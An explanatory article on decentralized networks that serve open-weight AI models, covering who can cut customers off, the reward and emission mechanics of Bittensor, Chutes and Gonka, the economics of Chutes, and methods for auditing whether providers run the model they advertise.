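# Decentralized and permissionless networks for serving open-weight AI models

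## What these networks are and how a request passes through one

A decentralized inference network sells the use of AI models that run on other people's computers. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The customer, the machine's owner and the model's maker have usually never dealt with one another. A public protocol coordinates the work, often using a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers so that no single one can rewrite it) and a coin, which is a tradable unit on that ledger. Better-known examples include Bittensor, Gonka, Akash and Petals, which differ considerably. Many such networks advertise that no central operator can refuse a customer.

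These networks all depend on open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and those of the larger models take up hundreds of gigabytes. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model. In late November 2026, Gonka was serving three such models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Anthropic's Claude models cannot run there because Anthropic does not publish their weights.

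### Who can cut a customer off

Most people who use an AI model rent it from a provider. The customer opens an account and receives an API key, a long password that their software attaches to every request. The provider's server checks the key, runs the model and bills for tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads and writes. The provider can end a customer's access in a moment by deleting the key, perhaps because of an unpaid bill, a prompt that looked dangerous or a new entry on a sanctions list. Ending a particular customer's access against their will is called revocation.

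The publisher of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies that already exist. The model runs without contacting the publisher, who cannot see which copy answered which prompt. On Gonka, for instance, each machine owner downloads the weights to local storage before joining. The publisher can still keep its next model closed or sue someone who breaks the license.

A copy of the model file is of little use without a machine to run it on, though. Gonka requires at least 320 gigabytes of graphics memory for each node that serves a model, about ten times what a top gaming card holds. So the customer still needs someone else's hardware, and any intermediary who controls access to that hardware can refuse service. Decentralized networks try to remove the intermediary's power to refuse.

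Olshansky, Rodríguez Colmeiro and Li (2024) made an early complaint about intermediaries, writing in *Decentralized AI*, a paper for POKT Network, that central services "can censor users at will". POKT had paid independent operators since 2020 to answer applications' queries to blockchains, and the paper proposed handling prompts in the same way. Suppliers would run the models, and separate businesses called gateways would sell a polished service on top. An application that distrusted the gateways could go straight to the suppliers, but it would have to manage its own reliability. Olshansky and colleagues expected most applications to use a gateway.

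### One request from start to finish

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), which proposes an inference market that needs no coin, describes five roles that cover most of what happens to a request. A requester sends the job. A gateway accepts it and picks a machine, and a worker (the machine's owner) runs the model. An auditor checks some of the results, and a settler releases the money. One party can hold several of these roles, and often does.

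Gonka, which has its own blockchain and a coin called GNK, keeps the roles fairly separate. The customer starts at the website of a broker, an independent business that resells access to the network. According to Gonka's *Developer Quickstart*, the broker issues the API key and decides prices, payment methods, rate limits and how data is handled. The customer's software then sends the same kind of message it would send to OpenAI, changing only the address, key and model name.

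The broker's gateway needs an open session, which Gonka calls a devshard, before it can forward a request. The gateway locks a deposit on the blockchain for each session, and Gonka's *Run your own gateway* gives an example of about 5 GNK. The network then spreads requests over the available hosts (machine owners), sending more to those that have proved more computing power. One host's GPU, the processor that runs the model, produces the answer, and the gateway returns it to the customer.

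The network checks work after delivery by rerunning a random share of requests on other hosts, and a host that returned bad work can lose collateral. Charges for individual requests stay off the blockchain until the gateway closes the session and submits one settlement. The chain then pays the hosts, takes its fees and returns the unused part of the deposit to the wallet that made it, which belongs to the broker or to a service that opens sessions for the broker. The chain can therefore show what a broker's sessions cost, but only the broker manages the customer's account and key.

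Hosts also earn emissions, which are newly created coins that a network pays to its participants. Gonka mints a fixed amount of GNK each epoch (roughly a day) and divides it among hosts according to their proven computing power.

Chutes arranges the same steps around a single operator. It is one of the markets on Bittensor, a blockchain whose coin is TAO. A customer signs up with a Google or GitHub account, or just a username, and adds money through the payment company Stripe or in TAO. All requests to language models go to one web address (Chutes, 2026). The server behind that address, which Chutes calls the "central validator and API server", builds the software that the machines run, tests the machines and relays the requests. On Bittensor, a validator checks and scores machine owners' work, while on many other blockchains the word means a computer that produces blocks. For language models,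 the program on each machine accepts only signed calls from the validator, so a customer who found a machine's address still could not use it.

Customer payments are less directly linked to machine owners' rewards on Chutes than on Gonka. Customers add money to a dollar balance that Chutes keeps. Machine owners receive a share of emissions that depends on how much computing time they supplied over the previous seven days.

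Some designs check an answer before delivering it. *HadAgent* (Jimenez, Weatherspoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype in which a coordinating node sends the request to a machine, evaluates the result and puts it to a vote among other coordinators. A newcomer's answer reaches the customer only after the vote, while machines with a good record answer at once. This delay gives the customer more certainty about a newcomer's work. Because the coordinators have a say over every request, the prototype has to assume that more than half of them are honest.

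### The main designs

Gonka and Chutes are both inference markets that use coin emissions to attract machine owners. Chutes is subnet 64 of Bittensor, a framework for many coin-rewarded markets, which it calls subnets. Each subnet has its own task, owner and coin, in addition to Bittensor's TAO. According to Bittensor's *Understanding Subnets*, the subnet's owner writes the rules, machine owners (miners) do the work and validators score them. The blockchain combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more coins behind them, and distributes emissions accordingly. The miners' work happens off the blockchain and need not be inference. On subnet 14, for example, they mine Bitcoin.

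GPU marketplaces such as Akash and io.net rent out computers, usually by the hour. The customer loads the weights and runs the model without any shared gateway for prompts. A marketplace can also supply the hardware for an inference network. Olshansky and colleagues described a hypothetical POKT supplier that would use several GPUs leased on Akash to answer prompts.

Swarms split one model across several machines. Each machine holds some of the model's layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation, and passes its intermediate results to the next machine. Petals, a swarm that came out of academic research, relies on volunteers. Parallax adds a scheduler that decides which layers to place on each machine when the machines differ in capability.

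Venice, Phala and NEAR AI are closer to ordinary providers. Each runs its own gateway and takes cryptocurrency for inference. They mainly advertise privacy. Phala and NEAR AI rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware that isolates a running program so that the machine's owner cannot read its data.

| Design | Example | Who runs the gateway | Who owns the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
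| Coin-rewarded market | Chutes, on Bittensor | Chutes | Independent miners |
| Coin-rewarded market | Gonka | Brokers, through wallets that a governance vote has approved | Independent hosts |
| GPU marketplace | Akash, io.net | Usually the customer, on the leased machine | Data centers and individuals who list their hardware |
| Swarm | Petals, Parallax | No fixed party; the customer's own software or a scheduler finds the machines | Volunteers, or the members of a group |
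| Company paid in cryptocurrency | Venice, Phala, NEAR AI | The company | The company, or data centers that it hires |

The last column makes the coin-rewarded markets look a little better than they are. In its instructions for miners, Chutes asks them to enter the hourly price they pay for each GPU, and it names Latitude and Massed Compute as places to get one. Many "machine owners" are therefore probably renting from a hosting company and are subject to its terms of service.

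### Three meanings of "permissionless"

Chutes launched with the announcement that "permissionless AI compute" had arrived. "Permissionless" means open to anyone without approval, but it could refer to supplying a machine, buying inference, or getting a particular model to run.

The networks come closest to being permissionless for suppliers. On a Bittensor subnet, nobody reviews applications. A newcomer pays to register, and places are limited to 256 by default, according to Bittensor's *The network*. When a subnet is full, the newcomer replaces the lowest-ranked participant whose initial period of protection has ended. Gonka requires 320 gigabytes of memory and about 10 GNK in fees, plus collateral from hosts who want full rewards. Chutes describes its miners as "anonymous and permissionless" and removes any machine that fails a check. These requirements would keep out most people who own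 a computer, but they concern money, hardware and performance, and nobody has to approve the applicant.

To buy computing power directly on Gonka, a buyer must open a session from a listed account, and only a governance vote can add an account to the list. Under the rules in Gonka's *FAQ*, only hosts can vote, so the people who sell computing power decide who may buy it directly. Everyone else goes through a broker. A would-be broker without a listed account can use OpenBroker, a service run by trusted community members, which opens sessions from its own listed wallet. The broker then doesn't need a vote but depends on OpenBroker's cooperation.

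Customer access to Gonka used to be more open. An earlier guide had customers sign each request with their own private key and send it to a randomly selected endpoint, without a broker. Gonka now describes access as "guarded while protocol-level request validation is being completed", which suggests that the list is meant to be temporary, but it gives no end date.

Chutes, by contrast, requires only a username to open an account, which is less than most ordinary providers ask for. But the operator can also close accounts, so easy sign-up is little indication of whether a customer will keep access.

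The networks differ in who chooses the models. Gonka's hosts vote on every addition, update and removal. Chutes says that developers can "deploy, scale, and run any AI model" on its network, but Chutes builds the software images that the machines run, and its TEE machines run only images that Chutes has signed. A customer who leases a GPU can load any model that fits in its memory. POKT's plan let suppliers offer any model and see whether customers came.

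A network can be open in some of these three ways and not in others. Gonka lets anyone with the hardware supply machines, but it restricts direct buying and puts its choice of models to a vote. Chutes is open to suppliers and, within its build system, to models, but every purchase passes through one operator. A company that takes cryptocurrency and doesn't ask for a name might be the easiest to buy from, yet accept no outside machines. For someone worried about being cut off, openness in buying matters most. Openness in the choice of model comes next, since a network can also end a customer's useful access by dropping the one model the customer's software depends on.

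### Measuring how decentralized a network is

Lin and Zhang break decentralization into four powers: owning the machines, keeping the history of jobs and payments, judging the work, and releasing the payment (which they call "value"). Decentralizing one power does not decentralize the others. They think a network should start with one operator who is responsible for delivery, then hand over the powers one at a time, with public evidence at each stage. For the machines, the evidence would be the share of jobs that independent owners served. For the history, it would be receipts that outsiders can check. For judging, it would be error rates published by an independent body of auditors. Control over payment would count as shared once several operators honored the same receipts and paid out on them.

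Their example of an early stage is BeeNet, a live network without a coin. It has begun to hand over only the ownership of compute, and its operator still runs the audits. In October 2026 Lin and Zhang sent BeeNet 32 requests and received 32 answers. Every answer carried the same hardware label, so the test could not show how machines with independent owners behave. Even the ownership of compute is hard to verify from outside.

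Gonka ranks high on this scale because independent hosts own the machines and check one another, and the blockchain holds and pays out settlements. Chutes ranks lower. Independent miners supply its machines, and Bittensor's blockchain records scores and pays emissions, but the default miner settings list only Chutes' own validator, and Chutes holds customers' balances in its own accounts.

Yet a Gonka customer whose broker cancels their key loses access, just as a Chutes customer would. The four powers do not include admitting customers. In Lin and Zhang's design, every job goes through a gateway. A worker can dispute a gateway's refusal to sign a receipt, but Lin and Zhang describe no similar remedy for a requester whom the gateway refuses to serve. The last stage does offer a choice of operators, so losing one no longer ends the network. Gonka's customers already have a similar choice,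 since they can sign up with another broker. This competition protects a customer as long as at least one broker will accept them.

A similar gap runs through the most formal statement of the design aim. In March 2026 Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, brought the idea to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Their first principle was "Open Participation": anyone may contribute computing power without central admission. The August revision, *An Architecture for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Large Language Model Inference* (2026), is still a work in progress and defines no standard. It separates five properties:

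- ownership of the computing resources;
- custody of the model files;
- control over which machines join and which work they get;
- control over the checking of results;
- governance of changes to models and rules.

The revision calls for each network to disclose which of these remains centralized, and it does not count a system as decentralized merely because its machines are far apart. Custody and governance are useful additions to Lin and Zhang's four powers, which don't cover the weak point in a network where one party stores the only copy of a model or can withdraw the model for everyone.

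But a "participant" in both versions is someone who contributes resources. The customer is a "client", and none of the five properties concerns whether a client gets served. The request procedure does more for clients than these properties do, because it lets a client choose each machine on its route through the network without a broker. This direct access was promised in POKT's paper, and Gonka has withdrawn it for now. Each machine can still reject the request and give a reason, and the client then has to find another.

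Wang and colleagues also allow for broader interventions. In their draft, they require every network to name the rule under which someone can revoke a model's published description or suspend service in an emergency, but they do not specify who. They also write that the architecture cannot decentralize economic power or the ownership or licensing of models.

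## How machine owners are recruited and paid

A machine owner pays for a GPU and its electricity whether or not any customers turn up. Networks can cover that cost by passing on what customers pay, or by minting new coins and giving them to machine owners, who sell them to investors. Akash relies on customers, Bittensor relies mostly on new coins, and Gonka uses both. The mix matters to customers who worry about being cut off, because owners who joined for the coins can leave when the coins lose value, and customers then lose service even though no one refused them.

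### From scores to coins on Bittensor

A Bittensor subnet can mint one of its own coins for its participants with each new block, which arrives every 12 seconds. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, 18% goes to the subnet's owner, 41% to the miners and 41% to the validators. The validators share their part with people who stake coins with them, meaning they lock up coins to back a validator. The chain usually pays out every 360 blocks, or about every 72 minutes. At one coin per block, each payout gives the owner 64.8 coins, the miners 147.6 coins as a group, and the validators the same amount as the miners.

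Yuma Consensus is the calculation that divides the miners' 147.6 coins among them. Each validator scores every miner, and the chain rescales each validator's scores so that they add up to 1. For each miner, it then finds the highest score that validators with about half of the stake or more would support. This is the stake-weighted median, and the chain cuts any higher score down to it. If S(i) is validator i's share of the stake, W(i,j) is the score it gave miner j, and C(j) is the median for that miner, then:

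```
R(j) = Σ S(i) × min( W(i,j), C(j) )    summed over all validators i
I(j) = R(j) / Σ R(k)                   summed over all miners k
```

I(j) is the fraction of the miners' coins that miner j receives. Suppose three validators score two miners, X and Y. Validators A and B score honestly, while C wants Y to receive as many coins as possible.

| Validator | Share of stake | Score for X | Score for Y | Score for Y after clipping |
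|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 35% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Validators with 75% of the stake gave X a score of 0.6, so that is X's median. Only C scored Y above 0.4, so clipping lowers C's score for Y from 1 to 0.4. R is then 0.45 for X and 0.40 for Y, which gives X 52.9% of the coins (78.1) and Y 47.1% (69.5). Without clipping, Y would have received 55%. C still raised Y's share by about seven percentage points above the 40% that A and B favored, because clipping only lowers scores and so leaves C's zero for X unchanged.

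This also reduces C's own earnings. A validator builds up "bonds" in the miners it scores, in proportion to its stake and its clipped scores, and its pay is the sum of each bond multiplied by that miner's I(j). By default, a round's new bonds count for 10% and the old ones for 90%, so a validator that recognizes a good miner early earns more once the others recognize it too. If the scores in the table stayed the same until the bonds settled, C would get 11.8% of the validators' coins despite holding 25% of the stake, a loss of about 19.5 coins a round. Y gains only 10.4 coins, so C would lose money even if it owned Y.

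All this assumes that several validators score independently, but on Chutes they mostly don't. Chutes describes running a validator on its subnet as extremely complex and expensive, and hopes other validators will assign their stake to an existing one instead. If there is only one set of scores, the median is that set, so nothing is clipped and a miner's pay depends on Chutes' own formula.

Chutes' *Scoring Metrics and Weights* lists four components of a miner's score. Computing work counts for 55%, adjusted for the type of GPU and for typical speeds. The number of jobs completed without errors counts for 25%. Another 15% depends on how many different applications the miner keeps running at once, and the last 5% on how often it won a bounty, a bonus for starting an application that needed a machine. The formula does not include the price the customer paid, so a miner earns as much from a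 free user as from a paying one. It also gives miners a strong reason to comply with Chutes' validator, which controls both their income and their access to customers.

Most home computers can't qualify. Each GPU server needs its own fixed internet address and about as much ordinary memory as graphics memory, and the miner has to run at least one more server for the control software. Chutes warns that machines rented from the cheap marketplaces Vast and Runpod will not work. Good miners stand out mainly through their version of Gepetto, the program that decides which applications to load on which machines. Chutes recommends that miners rewrite it.

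It is hard to tell whether Bittensor's payments reward good work more generally. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined nearly two years of data from 64 subnets, ending in February 2025. Miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with their own stake, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with a performance score called trust. Lui and Sun concluded that economic power translates directly into earnings, but the formula above does not include a miner's own stake. Miners are also paid in stake, so successful miners would hold more of it even if holding stake did not increase their earnings. The trust score measured how far validators agreed about a miner, which is only a rough guide to the quality of the miner's answers.

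### How subnets compete for new TAO

Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much newly minted TAO each subnet received. An upgrade called dynamic TAO, or dTAO, replaced their votes with a market. It gave every subnet its own coin and a pool of that coin and TAO, where anyone can swap one for the other. In the simplest case, the price is the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the number of subnet coins in it, so if a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 20,000 subnet coins, each coin costs 0.05 TAO. Buyers add TAO to the pool and remove subnet coins, which raises the price.

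The chain now mints half a TAO per block and divides it among the subnets by this formula:

```
share of subnet i = p(i) × (1 − b(i)) / Σ p(k) × (1 − b(k))
```

Here p is a moving average of the subnet coin's price in TAO, and b is the fraction of the miners' last payout that the subnet withheld by sending it to its owner's addresses. If a subnet's coin averages 0.08 TAO and the subnet withheld a quarter of its miners' last payout, it counts as if its coin averaged 0.06 TAO.

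This is the third version of the rule. The first also used prices, but Bankless points out that a coin's price can stay high in a small market with little money behind it. In November 2025 Bittensor switched to net inflows, so a subnet received new TAO only if investors had put more in than they took out. It returned to prices in June 2026, using an average that moves extremely slowly for new subnets to discourage short bursts of buying. Under all three versions, people who trade subnet coins decide where new TAO goes, so a subnet with satisfied customers would still receive little if investors weren't interested in its coin.

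The new TAO doesn't go straight to miners. Normally the chain adds it to the subnet's pool together with a matching number of new subnet coins, which leaves the price unchanged. On older subnets it uses a growing part of the TAO to buy subnet coins from the pool, which supports the price. The miners receive subnet coins from a separate stream, the one that the chain splits 18/41/41, and have to sell them. A miner's daily income in dollars is therefore:

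```
miner's fraction I × subnet coins for all miners × coin's price in TAO × TAO's price in dollars
```

### Proof of compute on Gonka

Gonka measures the hosts' hardware instead of asking validators for scores. During a timed period called a Sprint, all hosts run a test calculation as many times as they can. Each attempt has its own number, called a nonce. Gonka's *Designing a Compute-Native Decentralized Economy* (2025) describes a host's weight as proportional to the number of valid nonces it submits. The time limit prevents a slow machine from matching a fast one by running longer. A host's weight determines its share of new coins and its voting power.

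Only 20% of the weight counts automatically. The host has to lock up GNK as collateral to activate the rest:

```
required collateral = total weight × 0.8 × collateral per unit of weight
active weight = 20% of total weight + (deposit / required collateral) × 80% of total weight
```

Gonka gives the example of an H100, a data-center GPU, that produces about 1,600 nonces per epoch. At the original default of 0.0625 GNK per unit, activating its full weight would take a deposit of 80 GNK. A host that deposited 40 GNK would have an active weight of 960, made up of the 320 that needs no deposit and half of the remaining 1,280. If the active weight of the whole network were 10 million, that host would earn about 31 GNK from the first epoch's reward of 323,000 GNK, compared with about 52 GNK at the full weight of 1,600.

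The collateral rule took effect after 180 epochs, and it favors early hosts. Rewards unlock gradually, and a host can't use locked coins as collateral. According to Gonka, no exchange listed GNK when it wrote its FAQ, and mining was the main legitimate way to obtain it. A newcomer with no coins would start on a fifth of the full rate and build up from there. Under the defaults in the 2025 design, a host would lose 20% of its collateral for cheating or returning bad results and 10% for missing more than 5% of the work.

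The pot of new coins shrinks a little every epoch:

```
epoch reward = 323,000 × exp(−0.000475 × epochs since launch)
```

The total reward per epoch would fall to about 271,600 GNK after 365 epochs and to half its initial value after roughly 1,460 epochs, or four years. This total doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so each GPU earns less when more of them join.

In addition to new coins, Gonka pays hosts customers' fees according to the inference work they do. It sets a price for each model and adjusts it with every block as demand changes. The 2025 design made inference free for the first 90 epochs, so new coins were the hosts' only income from Gonka during that period. Hosts could wait for paying customers as long as they believed they could eventually sell their GNK.

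### The lease auction on Akash

On Akash, machine owners, called providers, bid for customers' jobs. A customer writes a file that lists the number and type of GPUs the job needs, the amount of memory, the software to run, and the highest price the customer will pay. Posting this file creates an order on Akash's blockchain, and the customer puts a deposit in escrow, an account on the chain that neither side can empty at will. Providers run software that watches for orders and bids on those their machines can handle. The customer compares the bids and accepts one, which creates a lease.

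The customer's software then sends the job details directly to the provider, whose machine downloads and starts the program. Payment comes out of escrow for as long as the lease runs. With a deposit of $50 and a bid of $2.20 an hour, the machine would run for almost 23 hours before the customer had to add money. Either side can end the lease earlier, and the customer gets back whatever the provider hasn't earned.

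Customers don't have to accept the lowest bid. They might pay more for a provider in a particular country or one with a better record. Providers can also decline to bid on an order or close a lease they no longer want. But a provider's refusal covers only its own machines, and the customer can post the same order again and hope for another bid.

Akash's chain also mints coins, but these mainly reward the people who secure the blockchain. Providers depend on rent, so an idle GPU earns nothing from the auction. This makes it harder to build a large supply of machines before customers arrive, but any profit a provider makes comes from people who wanted to use the machine.

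### Who pays for Chutes' low prices

In April 2026, Own Your Mind's *Chutes* found that Chutes charged $0.27 per million input text tokens and $1.00 per million output text tokens for DeepSeek V3.1. Together.ai, a conventional provider, charged $0.60 and $1.70. Own Your Mind attributed the discount to Bittensor's emissions, which it valued at about $60 million a year for Chutes, compared with $1.3 million to $2.4 million in customer revenue. Without the subsidy, it wrote, Chutes would have to charge about $1.41 per million text tokens to break even.

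The revenue and the break-even price came from *Peeling back the layers of Bittensor's valuation* (2026), a report by the research firm Pine Analytics. Pine assumed that Chutes received 14.4% of all new TAO, or about 518 TAO a day. At $275 each, that comes to $52 million a year (Own Your Mind used a price of $320). Pine then divided the $52 million by the number of text tokens Chutes would process in a year at 101 billion a day, which gives $1.41 per million tokens.

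So the $1.41 is the subsidy per million text tokens and isn't based on what the machines cost to run. Had Chutes processed half as much text with the same emissions, its "break-even price" would have doubled. The figure also includes the validators' and subnet owner's shares as costs of serving customers. Counting only the miners' 41% gives $0.58, less than the $0.88 that Pine quotes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at Together.ai.

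Another problem with Pine's $52 million figure is that the TAO goes into the pool, while miners are paid in Chutes' own coin. The TAO Daily's *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal* makes this objection to critics of Bittensor in general. A more direct estimate of miners' pay uses the price of Chutes' coin, which CoinMarketCap showed at about $10.74 around the beginning of December 2026. At the full rate, miners receive 2,952 coins a day, worth about $11.6 million a year at that price, and all participants together receive about $28 million a year. These sums are large for a service with a few million dollars in revenue, but much smaller than $52 million or $60 million.

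The revenue figure is also doubtful. The TAO Daily's *Full Recap of Chutes’ NS*, which reports a presentation by the Chutes team, puts revenue at more than $1.3 million in 90 days. That rate would produce about $5.3 million a year, more than twice Pine's upper figure. Pine doesn't explain how it derived its lower figure of $1.3 million a year, and it may have mistaken a quarter's revenue for a year's.

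Chutes itself doesn't deny that it was selling at a loss. Agar (2026), in *From Volume to Value*, a business update for Chutes in March, listed what the company had recently stopped doing:

- serving a free quota to about 11,000 users, at a cost of about $6 per user per month;
- hosting a private model that cost nine times what it earned;
- letting three or four companies run their traffic through $20 monthly subscriptions, with up to $6,400 of usage on one account.

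Over six weeks, the number of text tokens processed fell by 45% and revenue fell by about a quarter, so revenue per million text tokens rose from $0.10 to about $0.14. Agar (2026) reported in *Last Week in Chutes* that this figure had reached a record $0.34 by July 20, with a 90-day average of $0.28.

Agar's March figures give conflicting evidence on whether $0.34 was enough to cover the cost of the machines. The free quota used about 10 billion text tokens a day, so at $6 per user it cost roughly $0.22 per million tokens, and by July Chutes would have been comfortably above that. But Agar also reported revenue of $5.89 per GPU. He gave no time period, though a day seems most likely, since $5.89 an hour would have been well above the going rent. Pine puts the cost of an H100 at $40 to $50 a day. On these numbers, revenue per GPU covered only about an eighth of the cost of an H100, though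 Chutes uses many kinds of GPU, some much cheaper.

The second comparison is probably more accurate for March, because the $6 may leave out what miners received in coins. Chutes has clearly raised its revenue per text token since then. But a single break-even price for the whole service is a poor guide to any one model. In August, *Last Week in Chutes* (Khan, 2026) listed input for Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B at $0.0245 per million text tokens and output from DeepSeek V4 Flash at $1.32.

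### What a halving does to a miner's income

Bittensor has a limit of 21 million TAO and halves the rate at which it issues new TAO as it approaches that limit. The first halving, on December 15, 2025, reduced daily issuance from 7,200 TAO to 3,600 (Fortune, 2025). Own Your Mind expected the next one in December 2026 and another a year later, and called the coming deadline the test of whether Chutes could survive. Pine expected a halving in late 2026 or 2027.

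Neither forecast fits Bittensor's rules. Halvings depend on how much TAO exists, and the second one comes at 15.75 million. That is 5.25 million more than the first threshold of 10.5 million, or about 1,458 days of issuance at 3,600 TAO a day, which puts the next halving in December 2029 at the earliest. It could come later because the chain subtracts registration fees from the total and can issue that TAO again, according to Learn Bittensor's *TAO Halving*. Bittensor has put the total at about 11.2 million, some 4.5 million short of the second threshold.

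A TAO halving wouldn't directly cut miners' pay. Learn Bittensor's *Halving Mechanisms in Bittensor* says it halves what the chain adds to the subnets' pools but doesn't change how many subnet coins miners receive. Each subnet's coin has a separate halving, which does halve the number miners receive. According to Taostats' *Halving*, the first comes when the subnet has issued 10.5 million of its coins.

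A miner who earns 1% of the miners' coins on Chutes receives 29.5 coins a day, worth about $317 at the December price. If the machines cost $250 a day, the miner makes a profit of $67. If coin prices stay fixed, a TAO halving doesn't affect this profit, but a halving of the issuance of Chutes' own coin cuts the income to about $159, and the miner loses $91 a day. Steady customer revenue doesn't reduce the loss, because the scoring formula gives the miner no share of it. Even if Chutes passed on every dollar of revenue, income would still fall by about 48% at Pine's lowest ratio of $22 in emissions to $1 in revenue.

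Chutes' miners have probably not been through such a halving yet. A subnet that had minted the maximum of two coins per block since dTAO began (one for participants and one for the pool) would have issued about 9.5 million coins by early December 2026 and would reach the halving threshold of 10.5 million in February 2027. Chutes should reach it later because the TAO halving has slowed the supply of new coins to its pool.

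Assuming a fixed price is generous, though. DefiLlama valued the TAO in Chutes' pool at about $34.5 million in late November 2026. If miners sold a year's pay of $11.6 million into that pool, with no new TAO and no other buyers, the coin's price would fall by more than 40%. A TAO halving reduces the new TAO going into the pool, so it can hurt miners by lowering the coin's price even if they receive the same number of coins.

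Miners can leave instead of accepting the loss. They share a fixed number of coins, so when some leave, the others earn more. If all miners had similar machines and costs, half of them would have to leave after a halving of the subnet's coin for the rest to earn as much as before. Customers would then share half as many machines, unless Chutes raised its prices and used the money to pay miners to stay. On Gonka, the same reduction takes about four years, so hosts have more time to find paying customers.

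## Checking that a stranger ran the right model

A machine owner can make more money by running a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family or a quantized copy, which stores its weights with fewer digits to save memory. The customer sees only text and may not notice. Unpaid volunteers gain nothing from the substitution, but Lin and Zhang argue that payment gives owners a reason to provide less than the customer ordered.

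Bitcoin miners make an enormous number of guesses to find a valid number, but anyone can check the winning guess with a single calculation. There is no such shortcut for checking a language model's answer, and the obvious way to do it is to run the same model again on similar hardware.

Even then, two honest runs can disagree. A GPU rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, and everything after that word may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with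 randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. Punishing every mismatch would therefore penalize many honest owners.

### What audits of paid services found

The most alarming evidence comes from conventional resellers rather than decentralized networks. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models at each of three popular services with LLMmap, a program that compares a model's answers to a set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers looked like those of a different model from the one advertised. In three more, LLMmap matched the answers to the advertised model, but they were unusually far from the official ones.

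Some of these results look like cheating. Two services' "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model, and one service's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5 7B. But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller probably wouldn't save money that way, so a misread fingerprint or careless routing seems more likely. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six of their own endpoints, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. A 3% rate of false flags would explain about one of the 11 mismatches.

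A match didn't guarantee the same performance either. LLMmap recognized Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The services may have changed its settings or limited its reasoning.

Most of these models were closed, and the results cover only three of the 17 services. Karvonen and colleagues ran a test closer to the situation on a decentralized network. In November 2025 they compared the output of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, from five providers with the output of their own copy, using about 500,000 tokens from each provider. Groq's output was close to that of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's was consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, though Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt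 format that probably accounts for much of the difference. These results don't prove cheating, and Llama 3.1 8B is so cheap to run that a provider would gain little by replacing it.

Customers have trouble running such tests on their own. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the available tests work. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized copy did no better than guessing. Benchmarks didn't help much, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge exam and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A statistical comparison of many answers could sometimes detect a quantized model, but it did no better than chance when the provider used the quantized copy for only 20% of requests.

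A newer test is cheaper and seems to work better against complete substitution. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colors. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, using 250 requests per audit. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. However, a change to the hidden instructions can make the test flag the right model as a fake. The test would probably catch a careless gateway, but a dishonest gateway that recognized these odd questions could evade it by sending only them to the real model.

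### Running the work again

A network can demand more evidence from machine owners than a customer can. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, proposed an early scheme in which the customer sends a request to a random server and, with probability p, the network picks another server to answer it too. If the two answers match, both servers get paid. If they differ, the other nodes vote on who cheated, and the cheat pays a penalty. Honesty is the best strategy when:

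```
p > C / ((1 − r) × (R + S))
```

C is the cost of running the model once, R is the reward, S is the penalty, and r is the share of servers the cheat controls. If a run costs 1 cent, the reward is 1.5 cents, the penalty is 18.5 cents and the cheat controls 10% of the servers, the network has to repeat about 5.6% of requests. If the cheat controls half the servers, this rises to 10%.

The scheme depends on honest answers matching exactly, so Zhang and Wang require every server to use the same random seed and arithmetic that always rounds the same way. This conflicts with their assumption that two dishonest servers' answers never match unless the servers are colluding. If both servers independently switched to the same popular smaller model, the fixed seed and arithmetic would make their answers identical, and both would get paid.

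Later methods allow for small differences and also reduce the computing time needed for the second run. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and each step has to wait for the one before. A checker already has the finished answer and can process all of it in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of such a pass at three to five times that of generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained with the help of untrusted machines, says checking is up to 100 times faster. The checker still needs enough memory to hold the full model.

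### Fingerprints and shared seeds

*INTELLECT-2* used TOPLOC, a method that compares the model's internal numbers as well as its text. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the machine owner saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values least. The software packs them into a 258-byte polynomial, so a million tokens need about 8 megabytes. The checker runs the answer through its own copy of the model, finds the largest values and accepts the work if their differences from the saved values are below set limits.

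Ong and colleagues report no errors when they tested TOPLOC on several kinds of GPU and changed the model, the prompt and the numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found that TOPLOC's fixed limits, which are the same for every model, are too loose to catch subtle changes such as quantization. The fingerprints contain enough information to detect these changes, and a classifier trained on them did much better.

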